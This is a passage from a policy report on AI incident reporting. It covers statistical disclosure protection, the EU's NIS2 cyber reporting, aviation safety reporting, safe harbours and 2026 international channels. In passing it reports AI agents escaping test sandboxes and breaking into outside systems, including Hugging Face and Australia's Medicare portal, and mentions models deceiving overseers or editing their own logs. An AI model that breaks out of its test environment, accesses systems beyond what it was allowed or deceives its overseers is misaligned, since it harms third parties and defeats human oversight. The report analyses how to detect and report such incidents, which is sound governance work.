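The Office could also wait and publish three years together. If each year resembled the example, the smallest count above zero would rise from 1 to 3. But all three thefts might be C's, so the dominance rule could still hide them, and lawmakers would wait until 2029 for the details of 2026. The three-year periods must not overlap, because anyone who knew the 2026 figures could calculate those for 2029 by comparing a table for 2026 to 2028 with one for 2027 to 2029.

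### Adding random noise

Differential privacy is the only one of these protections with a mathematical guarantee. The publisher adds random noise to each count so that the result would be almost as likely if any one record were missing. Formally, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ by one record, and any set of possible outputs *S*, a publishing method *M* must satisfy:

P[*M*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D′*) in *S*]

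Smaller values of the privacy parameter ε (epsilon) give stronger protection. With ε = 1, including a given incident in the file can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. A rival who thought it 50% likely that the incident was in the file could become at most 73% sure after seeing the published numbers, whatever else they already knew.

The noise added to a table of counts usually comes from the Laplace distribution. The probability that this noise changes a count by *t* or more is e^(−ε*t*). With ε = 1, a count changes by one or more about 37% of the time, by two or more 14% of the time and by three or more 5% of the time. These errors would hardly matter in a census, but they are large relative to the counts here, which run from 0 to 4.

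This noise protects each incident separately, so a company with several filings gets less protection. Because A made four filings, the limit of 2.7 rises to e^4, or about 55, for all four together. The rival's estimate could then rise from 50% to 98%. To give a company with up to four filings the same protection as a single incident, the Office would need noise four times as large. That noise would move a count by four or more about 37% of the time.

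Noise weakens the attack that compares two states. If California and New York each added their own noise to a total with ε = 1, the difference between the totals would be wrong by one or more about 55% of the time, and E's single filing would be hard to detect. But both totals would cover the same incidents, so their ε values would add up to 2 and the limit would rise from 2.7 to 7.4.

The next table shows each method applied to the six detailed counts. In each pair, the first number is for internal use and the second is for other use.

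| Protection | Theft of weights | Loss of control | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1 | 1, 3 | 4, 2 |
| Minimum of three | 0, hidden | hidden, 3 | 4, hidden |
| Dominance rule (70%) | 0, hidden | hidden, 3 | hidden, 2 |
| Minimum with secondary suppression | 0, hidden | hidden, hidden | hidden, hidden |
| Wider categories | 5, combined with loss of control | See theft | 6 |
| Two-year delay | 0, 1 | 1, 3 | 4, 2 |
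| Laplace noise, ε = 1 (one possible result, rounded) | 1, 1 | 0, 3 | 5, 2 |

In the last row, a theft during internal use has appeared that never happened, and a real loss of control has vanished.

### What protection costs

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. Protection strong enough to hide a company removes much of that evidence. Suppose cases of internal deception double from two to four in a year. If the counts are published with enough random noise to protect a single incident, they would fail to show a rise about 14% of the time. The larger noise needed to protect a company would increase that to about 38%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Hiding or merging the counts would make the comparison impossible.

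Larger counts are easier to publish, but pooling more jurisdictions doesn't help if the same companies file everywhere. Suppose the EU's wider definition added three more cases from A and one more from B. The count for internal deception would rise from four to eight, but A would still account for 75% of it and the dominance rule would still prevent its publication. Expanding California's list of reportable incidents has the same limitation, because it adds incidents without adding companies.

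Ten more companies with one case each would bring the count to 14 and reduce A's share to 21%. Article 73 could eventually bring in such companies, as could a lower computing threshold. The Carnegie Endowment notes that a California agency must report annually from 2027 to inform decisions about the thresholds. With these additions, however, ten of the 14 cases would come from companies outside the original group, so readers would learn much less from the total about the developers of the most capable models.

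### Vetted analysts or named companies

Regulators could instead give the full filings to a small group of vetted analysts and publish written lessons for everyone else. The analysts would know which company filed what, so they could run the tests that a protected table rules out. An engineer would also learn more from "check whether your test network's package service can reach the internet" than from a count of security failures. New York's report could include such lessons under the clause on information relevant to safety.

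Lessons can identify companies too. Anyone in the industry who read that agents had escaped through a package service and attacked a site hosting AI models would think of OpenAI. To avoid this, the writer would have to keep the remedy and drop most of the story, which would make the lesson less persuasive. The public would also have to trust the analysts' conclusions without seeing the data. In California the analysts would probably have to work for the government, because the law's list of permitted recipients doesn't include outside researchers.

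The other alternative is to name the companies. CalMatters points out that the public won't know which AI models pose the threats described in California's report, because the report will be anonymous. A hospital choosing between two models could use that information, as could an investor or a voter. Naming companies would also prevent readers from blaming the wrong one and make suppression and noise unnecessary. NHTSA's crash data already identify the company that reported each crash.

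The argument against naming developers is that companies would have a stronger reason not to file doubtful events if each filing could become a headline. Named totals would also penalise the developers that search their logs most thoroughly. The lawsuit against OpenAI gives companies another reason for caution, although it concerns a breach that was already public. Naming a company before it has repaired a flaw could help attackers find it. Both states would have to change their laws to allow naming, because the laws require the reports to be anonymous.

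For the first few years, it seems better to give vetted analysts access to the filings and publish written lessons, with one or two broad totals each year. This would preserve more of the evidence than any protected table of this size and give companies less reason to withhold doubtful cases. The case for secrecy is much weaker once a developer has announced an incident and fixed the fault. The states could ask that developer for consent to name it, though each name they publish leaves fewer developers that could have made the remaining filings.

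## How the EU pools cyber incident reports under NIS2

The European Union already pools cybersecurity incident reports across borders under NIS2 (EUR-Lex, *Directive (EU) 2022/2555*, 2022). Because NIS2 is a directive, each member state has to write its requirements into national law. It covers medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors such as energy, transport, finance and health, and some others of any size, such as the companies that run internet domains. It therefore applies to thousands of organisations, far more than the handful of frontier developers covered by the AI laws.

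NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or of a digital service. Organisations have to report only significant incidents. According to an outline by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, these include events that could cause severe disruption, financial loss or damage to other people. The AI Act's definition, by contrast, covers only events that have already caused harm.

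### One incident from early warning to final report

A hypothetical Belgian cloud company has 800,000 users in the EU, some of them in Germany and Italy. On Monday morning customers complain that they cannot open their files. By 2 p.m. the company's engineers are fairly sure that intruders got in through a flaw in remote-access software and are encrypting customers' data.

NIS2's reporting deadlines run from when a company becomes aware of an incident, which may be later than the first complaint. A 2024 implementing regulation (available on EUR-Lex), which adds detail to NIS2 for some digital services, treats a company as aware once an initial assessment gives it "a reasonable degree of certainty". New York's 72-hour limit for reporting AI incidents starts at a similar point.

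Article 23 of NIS2, reprinted in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IV*, requires companies to report significant incidents in stages. Within 24 hours of learning of an incident, a company must send an early warning to its country's computer security incident response team, specialists who help organisations under attack, or in some countries and sectors to a regulator. The warning states whether the company suspects a malicious act and whether the incident is likely to affect other countries. Within 72 hours of learning of the incident, the company must send a fuller notification with a first assessment of the severity and any indicators of compromise, such as the intruders' network addresses.

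The final report is due a month after that notification and gives the probable root cause, the remedies and any effect abroad. If the attack is still going on, the company sends a progress report instead, and the final report is due a month after it has dealt with the incident. *NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110* adds that reporting should not take staff away from handling the incident.

Under NIS2, the first report is expected to be incomplete, but organizations must file later reports, so the authorities eventually learn the cause of the incident. California and New York, by contrast, let frontier developers decide whether to update their reports.

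### From one country to the others

Because the incident affects other member states, the Belgian authorities must then inform those states and ENISA without undue delay, while protecting the company's confidential information. Every member state must designate a single point of contact, and at the response team's request, Belgium's also forwards the notification to its counterparts in Germany and Italy. NIS2 limits exchanges of confidential information to what is necessary and proportionate.

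The forwarded notification is useful mainly because of the network addresses in it. A German team could search its own files for them and find that a hospital had reported an intrusion from one of them a week earlier. Neither country could have connected the two attacks using only its own information.

The other channel is slower and carries only anonymous data. Every three months, each contact point sends ENISA a summary with aggregated data. Every six months, ENISA reports its findings to the Cooperation Group, where governments discuss policy, and to the network of national response teams.

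| Document | Sender | Recipient | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Affected organisation | National response team or regulator | 24 hours |
| Incident notification | Affected organisation | National response team or regulator | 72 hours |
| Final report | Affected organisation | National response team or regulator | One month after the notification |
| Notice of a cross-border incident | National authorities | Other affected states and ENISA | Without undue delay |
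| Anonymised summary | Single point of contact | ENISA | Every three months |
| Findings | ENISA | Cooperation Group and response teams | Every six months |

The summaries come too late to help stop an attack. An incident in January would enter a summary after the end of March, and ENISA's findings might not reach the national teams until the summer. For emergencies, NIS2 sets up another network, EU-CyCLONe, made up of national crisis managers. It deals with large-scale incidents, which exceed one state's capacity to respond or have a significant impact on at least two states.

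### Near misses and thresholds

Reporting near misses is voluntary under NIS2. Under Springlex's *Article 30 Voluntary notification of relevant information* (2022), organisations that the directive covers may also report lesser incidents, threats and near misses. Organisations outside its scope may report significant incidents, threats and near misses. A voluntary report creates no new obligations for the sender, and the authorities may deal with compulsory reports first. The quarterly summaries include both compulsory and voluntary reports. If a Spanish company blocked the intruders from the Belgian example before they got in, it could report a near miss, which would add the intruders' latest addresses to the evidence.

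The 2024 implementing regulation sets numerical thresholds for a "significant" incident at cloud companies, data centres, search engines, social networks and several other digital services. An incident qualifies if it has caused or could cause a direct loss above €500,000 or 5% of the previous year's turnover, whichever is lower. It also qualifies if it could cause a death or the theft of trade secrets. For a cloud service, a complete outage of more than 30 minutes also qualifies, as does reduced service for over an hour that affects more than 5% of its EU users or more than 1 million, whichever is smaller. The Belgian company would reach that last threshold at 40,000 users.

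Two of the regulation's rules would have changed the outcome of cases described earlier if AI law had included them. Under one, a successful break-in counts as a reportable incident if the company suspects malice and the intruder could cause severe disruption, even if none has occurred yet. With a similar test for AI agents, California would not have needed to ask whether OpenAI's models deceived anyone when they broke into Hugging Face.

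The regulation also counts small incidents as one significant incident if two or more occur within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together exceed the financial threshold. An AI version could require a report when agents escape twice through the same gap, even if neither escape is reportable by itself. The rule applies only within one company, so it would not have linked the incidents that several developers had with the same evaluator.

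### What the pooled figures contain

ENISA began collecting incident reports before NIS2, starting with telecoms companies. According to ENISA, the first NIS Directive extended notification in 2018 to operators of essential services in other sectors. By the time it published *Spotlight on incident reporting of telecom security and trust services*, ENISA had 1,100 incidents from eight years of telecoms reports and four years of reports from trust services, such as electronic signatures.

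ENISA's *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (2025) lists 188 incidents from 26 member states and two countries of the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), a group of non-members with close economic ties to the EU. The 2023 total was 156, from the same number of member states and one EFTA country. Each country supplied fewer than seven incidents on average in 2024, about as few as a single AI regulator might receive. Only the pooled data were large enough to support any conclusion about a trend.

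Even then the trend was ambiguous, because the number of incidents rose by 20.5% while the hours of service that users lost fell significantly. AI regulators that published only a count of incidents would miss a difference like this.

In CERT.at's *Incident Reporting* (2026), Otmar Lendl of Austria's national response team criticised a chart of ENISA's wider statistics that he had seen at a meeting of the response teams. The chart's first eight years appeared to contain only telecoms incidents, labelled "other", and reports under the first NIS Directive began to appear in 2020. A reader who did not know this would mistake the addition of new sources for growth in incidents.

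Late national laws made this worse. *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* gave member states until 17 October 2024 to adopt their own versions. In February 2026 some had still not done so, and Lendl expected Austria's rules to take effect later that year. Each new law should bring a jump in reports, but the laws start at different times, so the EU chart spreads the jumps over more than two years. He suggests plotting reports by the number of months since each country's law began. AI regulators could do the same, because their reporting laws also start at different times.

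Lendl's biggest concern was a sudden change in the reported causes of incidents. For years, system failures far outnumbered malicious acts, but in 2025 malicious acts overtook them, and ENISA did not explain why in its charts. Lendl says that in Austria, voluntary reports involve malice much more often than compulsory ones do. In an invented example, 20% of compulsory reports and 80% of voluntary ones involve malice. With 100 compulsory and 20 voluntary reports, the malicious share is 30%. If voluntary reports rise to 150 the next year and nothing else changes, the share rises to 56%, even though attacks on the organisations that must report have not increased.

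Countries also report at very different rates. Lendl had heard from a mid-sized member state that files fewer reports than Austria, which looks suspicious. According to the Eurostat survey results in EUbusiness' *21.5pct of EU enterprises had ICT security incidents in 2023* (2025), 11.5% of Austrian firms had incidents with consequences, the lowest share in the EU, compared with 42.2% in Finland. A larger country whose firms have more incidents should be filing more reports than Austria. The survey also covers minor incidents, so it can't prove under-reporting, but officials can compare report counts with it as an independent check. AI regulators have no such survey of developers.

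Lendl did not think the figures were "fit for decision making". He called for ENISA to measure the differences in how countries report and show how widely they vary without naming them, but not for every country to report in the same way. ENISA already has some of the necessary information. Its *Incident reporting* describes an online tool that lists, for each sector and country, the reporting thresholds and an estimate of how many companies the rules cover. An analyst could use it to calculate reports per company and to see whether a high count comes from a low threshold.

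### Whether pooling has revealed anything new

No published case appears to show that the quarterly summaries revealed a cross-border pattern before anyone else noticed it. The patterns researchers have published come from broader or separate collections.

ENISA's annual review of threats does not rely on the compulsory reports alone. ENISA's *EU consistently targeted by diverse yet convergent threat groups* finds that 77% of the incidents reviewed were attempts to overwhelm a website with traffic, mostly by politically motivated hackers who targeted organisations across the member states. Only 2% of these hackers' incidents disrupted a service. An AI pool that added near misses to serious incidents could also fill up with minor events.

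*Cyber Activity Balance 2025*, by Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger, uses data from the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, which is separate from the NIS2 reports. The repository recorded 211 operations in 2024 and 179 in 2025, but the number of EU targets rose from 357 to 388. The average operation therefore hit about 1.7 EU targets in 2024 and 2.2 in 2025. The paper links this increase to attacks on suppliers and digital service providers.

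The fall in operations was visible only because the repository connects each target to the operation behind it. Anonymous national totals would have shown only the rise in victims. The forwarded notifications are therefore a better model than the quarterly summaries for AI regulators looking for a common cause.

### The proposed single entry point

A company that suffers a cyberattack in the EU may have to report it under several laws, including NIS2, data-protection law and the financial sector's law on digital resilience. The European Commission proposed a single EU entry point for these reports, which would pass each one to every authority entitled to it. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes the principle as "report once, share many". The proposal is part of the same package as the 2026 changes to the AI Act.

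Under the Commission's plan, ENISA would have had 18 months to build the system, or up to 24 if the system failed a test of its reliability or confidentiality. Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a set of Commission slides, puts the initial cost at €6 million, plus €500,000 for each additional law, and the staffing at eight people. According to the slides, the system could work without storing any reports centrally.

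France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden objected to the single entry point in March. Their paper, the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026), argues that companies trust their national response teams because those teams help them during an attack, and that the new system would come between companies and those teams. It also warns that one store of reports from 27 countries would be an attractive target for attackers. The Commission's option of no central storage would remove much of that risk, but companies might still trust an EU portal less than a team they know. The six governments wanted common deadlines, templates and definitions first, with an ENISA website to direct companies to the right national office.

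AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* reports that a vote planned for June was delayed after Germany and seven other states asked for more time. In October the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that this position would replace the EU entry point with one in each member state, supported by an EU information point. Negotiations can start once the European Parliament agrees its own position.

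National portals may cost more in total than a central system. The Commission estimates in its slides that a basic portal would cost each state between €150,000 and €1.5 million, or about €4 million to €40 million for all 27, although some already have portals. A central system is also feasible in principle. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report serious security incidents in products with digital components through one EU platform, according to Legal 500's *EU Legislation Roundup* (2026).

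The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) wants the entry point to cover the AI Act as well. This would help most with Article 73 reports, which go to national authorities. Frontier developers already send their EU reports to one place, the AI Office.

### What AI regulators could copy

NIS2 gives 27 countries the same definitions and deadlines, which is the strongest argument for treating it as a model. The results have been less uniform than that suggests, because member states adopted the law late and NIS2 allows them to set stricter rules. California, New York and Illinois have no shared law, but they copied each other's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word. Their reports could turn out to be more comparable than Europe's cyber reports if their offices interpret the wording the same way.

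ENISA's long experience is harder to reproduce. The AI Office could do similar work for Europe, and with a few dozen reports a year it would need a far smaller system than the one the Commission costed. The United States has no obvious equivalent body to pool the states' AI reports.

Standing response teams also give companies a reason to report early, because a team can help stop the attack. An AI regulator can rarely offer that help, since a frontier developer usually knows far more about its own model than the regulator does. But the regulator could warn developers when another company has had the same problem. Such warnings are also why forwarding NIS2 notifications is valuable.

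Legislators could copy some individual rules without building any of these institutions. For example, NIS2's reporting rules don't apply if another EU law already requires equivalent reports, but one test of equivalence is whether the cyber authorities have immediate access to those reports. California's federal route has no such condition, and legislators could add one.

### Where the comparison breaks down

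Thousands of organisations report under NIS2, so a total for the energy sector reveals little about any one company. Even so, Lendl notes that the response teams can't disclose figures for individual countries. A quarterly summary of reports from five frontier developers would reveal much more about each one, and its counts would be even smaller than the annual counts that California has to anonymise.

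The reports in the cyber pool also describe different events. A telephone network failure usually affects only one country, so 188 reports from 28 countries probably describe close to 188 failures. Frontier AI developers' filings overlap far more, so adding them up the same way would mostly count duplicates.

Cybersecurity reports are also easier to combine because network addresses, digital fingerprints of malicious files and standard numbers for known software flaws mean the same thing in every country. A German team can search for a clue from Belgium within minutes. AI has no agreed code for a model that edits its own logs or mistakes a real target for part of a test, so two officials could describe the same behaviour in words that no search would match.

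This difficulty is smaller when an AI agent attacks another organisation, because the agent leaves ordinary traces such as network addresses, stolen passwords and malicious software. A victim covered by NIS2 may also have to report the break-in. Regulators could then compare the victim's report with the developer's to look for attacks that the developer had missed. But victims miss attacks too, and two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into did not notice. The law may also prevent this comparison, since NIS2 allows authorities to exchange confidential information only where necessary to apply the directive, and it is unclear whether helping the AI Office would qualify.

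ENISA receives its summaries because the directive requires member states to send them, but no EU law can oblige California to take part. Countries outside the EU can join some of the work, as the two EFTA countries in the telecoms figures did, and NIS2 allows agreements that let other countries and international organisations take part in its networks. California is neither a country nor an international organisation, but it could still publish its totals using the same reporting periods and categories as the AI Office, without a treaty. The shared format would be most useful for broad totals, which are the safest figures to publish.

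## Trust between governments and companies, and the channels proposed in 2026

No law requires countries on different continents to exchange AI incident reports, so any exchange depends on companies and governments trusting the recipients not to use the information against them.

### What companies and governments fear

A company that reports an incident may be fined, give a plaintiff evidence, or show rivals and attackers where its systems fail. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* identifies legal exposure as a reason developers are reluctant to disclose. Silence is also risky. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the company said too little about other incidents.

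Companies may face less legal risk in the United States than their caution suggests. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, argue that developers mostly bear no responsibility when their agents break into other organisations. The federal computer-crime law requires proof that somebody intended the unauthorised access, which is hard to show when an agent acted on its own. Courts or legislators could change this, so a company's lawyers can't rely on it.

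Governments have their own reasons to withhold reports. Passing on a report may reveal how an intelligence agency learned of the event, or expose a weakness that the government hasn't yet repaired. An account of what a new model did also shows a rival state what such models can do. Some governments distrust the invitation to share. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Chinese officials at talks in Switzerland in 2024 dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the paper that China naturally sees American proposals to limit a capability "as being a trap".

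### OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which belongs to Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Fischer and Presta report that the company waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then e-mailed a general public inbox. OpenAI has since apologised and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

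The law probably didn't require even that e-mail. Australia has almost no rules on AI incident reporting. The breach injured nobody, so it would probably fall outside the American states' definition, as the Hugging Face breach did in California. The EU's code of practice might cover it, but the report would go to the AI Office, and Article 55 doesn't require anyone to inform a government outside the EU.

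The delay mattered because the Australians apparently had not noticed the intrusion. For a month they had no reason to search their logs, close the gap or check whether somebody else had used it. To do so they needed only the dates and the accounts or network addresses that the agent had used, not a finished investigation. NIS2 avoids such delays by separating the early warning from the final report.

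Australian leaders responded by considering "law enforcement and legislative responses", according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*. CNA also dates the breach to September, which is when it became public. An analyst who relied on that article would record a date three months too late and might fail to match the event with OpenAI's account.

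### How aviation persuaded pilots to report

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn TWA's.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots hesitated to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which knows aviation but doesn't license or punish pilots, to collect the reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976, with FAA funding.

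A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA a report with their name on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts, who include experienced pilots and controllers, read the report and may phone the reporter with questions. They then return the strip, stamped with the date, and remove the details that could identify anyone. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA and others who can fix it. A public database holds many of the anonymised reports.

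The dated strip gives the reporter limited immunity. If the FAA later finds that the pilot broke a rule, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if all of these conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years
- the pilot reported to NASA within ten days of the violation or of learning about it

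The FAA's rules also bar it from using the report itself as evidence, except where it concerns an accident or a crime.

NASA has received more than 2 million reports, recently about 100,000 a year, and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. But it doesn't verify most of what reporters write, and it warns that the number of reports can't be used to measure how common a problem is. For example, a pilot who thinks a controller saw a mistake has more reason to report it than a pilot whose mistake nobody saw.

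A newer programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), pools data from airlines. The FAA began it in 2007, and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, hosts the data. Airlines contribute flight-recorder data and their crews' voluntary reports, on the understanding that the FAA will not use them for enforcement. An airline can compare itself with the combined figures but cannot see another airline's data. In 2021 the US Transportation Department's inspector general counted 41 airlines taking part, accounting for 99% of US airline operations. Because ASIAS covers routine flights as well as those with safety problems, its analysts can calculate how often problems occur.

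The same audit found that the programme's ability to predict new risks was still years from completion and that FAA safety inspectors had limited access to its results. Collecting data also doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found that data the FAA already had showed 15,214 occasions in just over three years when helicopters and airliners had come close to each other near that airport.

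### Which features would work for AI

A neutral host is the easiest feature to copy, although no existing body fits the role perfectly. The UK's AI Security Institute has the expertise, and Lee and Hedlin write in a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo that its budget is nearly $90 million, six times that of its American counterpart. But agents have gone beyond their limits in the Institute's own tests, so it would sometimes be handling reports about itself. The Frontier Model Forum belongs to the developers. Other governments may also doubt that any national agency is neutral, even if it treats companies fairly.

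Removing names would protect companies much less than it protects pilots, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots and only a handful of frontier developers. The host would therefore have to limit who reads the reports. Removing names could work better for employees, since an engineer is harder to pick out among thousands of colleagues, but an engineer may still be identifiable if only a few people worked on a particular test.

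Immunity is harder to offer to AI companies than to pilots because many authorities could punish an AI company. A pilot mainly fears the FAA, so the FAA's promise is valuable. California could waive its own penalty, but the waiver would not bind New York, the AI Office or a victim who sues. The FAA's separate voluntary disclosure programme for airlines is a closer precedent because it covers companies. An airline normally receives a letter instead of a fine if it reports its own violation before the FAA learns of it, stops the violation and carries out an agreed fix. GovAI's proposed trials of legal protection for AI companies could use the same terms.

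Pilots also have a motive to report that AI developers lack, because they are on board if the aircraft crashes. When OpenAI's model entered the Medicare portal, most of the risk fell on Australians. Legal protection alone may therefore draw fewer candid reports from AI companies than from pilots.

An AI version of ASIAS would ask developers for failure reports and for routine data, such as counts of test runs and blocked attempts to reach the internet. The routine data would supply the measure of exposure that incident filings lack. But a combined total for five developers would hide each one's figures much less well than a total for 41 airlines.

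### Safe harbours and accountability

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from some legal consequences if it meets certain conditions, such as reporting an incident promptly. The case for it depends on how often hidden incidents are discovered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator fines companies $20 million for an incident they report and $30 million for one they hide. If 20% of hidden incidents are discovered, hiding one costs $6 million on average, so a company that considers only the fines will not report it.

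Cutting the fine for reported incidents from $20 million to $5 million would make reporting an incident cheaper than hiding it. This would weaken deterrence less than it seems to, because the company would have hidden the incident rather than pay $20 million, so its expected cost would fall only from $6 million to $5 million. If audits raised the chance of discovery to 50%, hiding an incident would cost $15 million on average, and the regulator could charge anything below that for a reported one. Better detection therefore lets a regulator obtain reports while reducing the fine by less.

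Critics object that companies would gain protection from serious claims by filing a short report. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop that makes a developer's other obligations effective. The objection is strong against a broad waiver, under which a developer could injure people, report the incident promptly and owe them nothing.

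The objection is much weaker against a rule as narrow as aviation's, which excludes accidents and crimes and waives the penalty but lets the finding of a violation stand. An AI version could cover only near misses and unintended breaches that hurt nobody, and leave victims free to sue. It could stop regulators from using the report as evidence but let them use the same facts if they found them elsewhere. Under a ten-day reporting limit like the FAA's, OpenAI would have lost its protection in the Medicare case because it waited a month.

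A safe harbour also gives a company little reason to report if it faces no penalty. If Fischer and Presta are right that most breakouts create no liability, a safe harbour offers American developers almost nothing in return for a report, and legislators would first need to create a duty to report. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests another incentive, which would not excuse any harm. Developers would pay a kind of bond in advance and get it back in stages as long as they participated in reporting in good faith.

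### The leaders' call and Singapore's pilot

On 21 September 2026, more than 20 leaders called for stronger control of frontier AI in a non-binding statement initiated by Norway's prime minister and Finland's president. According to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*, the leaders asked governments to share reports of serious safety incidents and coordinate their standards. They also asked United Nations members to explore an institution that could set standards and verify compliance. The signatories include the leaders of Canada and Australia, and 11 more countries, including France and Switzerland, have since endorsed the statement. Press reports do not name the United States among the supporters, although most frontier developers are American.

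Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a more specific plan at a follow-up meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission on 28 October. In a small pilot, willing countries would agree on incident categories and on what to share, then work out how to exchange that information securely. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* reports that he cited aviation as the model and wanted to test the idea before building any "elaborate new international architecture".

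Wong also pointed out that most information about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, while governments and businesses that use the models encounter serious failures and near misses themselves. Collecting accounts of these would add independent reporters, which compulsory filings lack. Participation would be voluntary, and CNA adds that the exchange would respect security and commercial sensitivities. However, users can report only what they notice, and they see little of what happens in developers' tests. The pilot would therefore complement developers' filings but could not replace them. The pilot did not appear to have started by early December.

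### The channel between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments took three years to agree on an incident channel. They first held high-level talks on AI dangers near San Francisco in 2023. The 2024 talks in Switzerland went badly, but that November the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times reports that in May 2026, alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model revived the idea of an emergency channel.

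The US and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue under the Trump administration in September, as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During President Xi's state visit that month, they agreed to create the channel and, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), to hold another round of dialogue in November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as referring to "SI incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence, and the Chinese government as referring to "AI incidents". The Trump administration uses its term for AI in general, so the two terms may mean the same thing. But if American officials later took "SI" to mean only the most advanced systems, the two sides could disagree about which incidents the channel covers.

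US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing models before release, and warned against "illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche's warning that, without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

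The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. The United States had not yet published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared. Bessent later said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. On 21 November the Taiwanese news site UDN reported, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, that both governments had confirmed the next AI dialogue for 27 November. By 4 December neither government appeared to have published a result or confirmed that the dialogue took place.

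Analysts disagree about what should trigger an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology consultant Paul Triolo suggests sending one when an AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A breach like the one in Australia would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

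Neither government can send an alert about an incident it doesn't know about, and Triolo says both would first need domestic rules requiring major companies to report. Lee and Hedlin, in the Delo commentary, find that neither side has such rules. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides oversight among several agencies. Many of the country's best technical experts also work in private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models or logs. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so their developers could report little about misuse after release.

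### The Super Intelligence Force and the OECD

President Trump's Super Intelligence Force is developing ways for companies to report breaches, hacks and other AI incidents to the federal government. Lee and Hedlin point out that it is not a regulator, and no federal law gives it a reporting duty to enforce. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September covers controls and audits but sets no deadlines for reporting incidents to the authorities. A federal reporting route created by the Force could become the American end of the channel with China, but companies would need to know whether their reports could reach prosecutors, the states or Beijing.

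The OECD's monitor avoids questions of confidentiality because it uses only public news, but as a result it provides little information about causes. Marko Grobelnik, a Slovenian digital adviser, told a conference in New Delhi that the monitor sorts incidents into 14 groups and that the counts jump before elections, but that it has no "notion of causality" (Business Standard, 2026).

| Channel | Members | Content | Confidentiality | Legal basis | Status in early December 2026 |
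|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' call | More than 20 leaders; 11 more countries since | Serious safety incidents; common standards | No published rules | Joint statement, not binding | Follow-up meeting on 28 October |
| Singapore's pilot | Any willing country | Serious failures and near misses, including users' | Secure exchange, details undecided | Voluntary | Proposal |
| US–China channel | Two governments | Alerts about serious incidents, with no published threshold | No published rules | Agreement between leaders | No published result from the November round |
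| Super Intelligence Force | US federal government | Breaches, hacks and other incidents | No published rules | No federal reporting duty | In preparation |
| OECD monitor and framework | Mostly rich countries; open to all readers | Incidents and hazards in the news; shared reporting questions | Public | Voluntary | Monitor running since 2023 |

Australia would not necessarily have learned of the Medicare breach sooner through any of these channels. Australia signed the leaders' call, but OpenAI is an American company. A pilot that relied on users would have needed somebody in Australia to notice the intrusion. The US–China channel covers only those two countries, the Super Intelligence Force would have no duty to pass a report on, and the OECD's monitor depends on the press.

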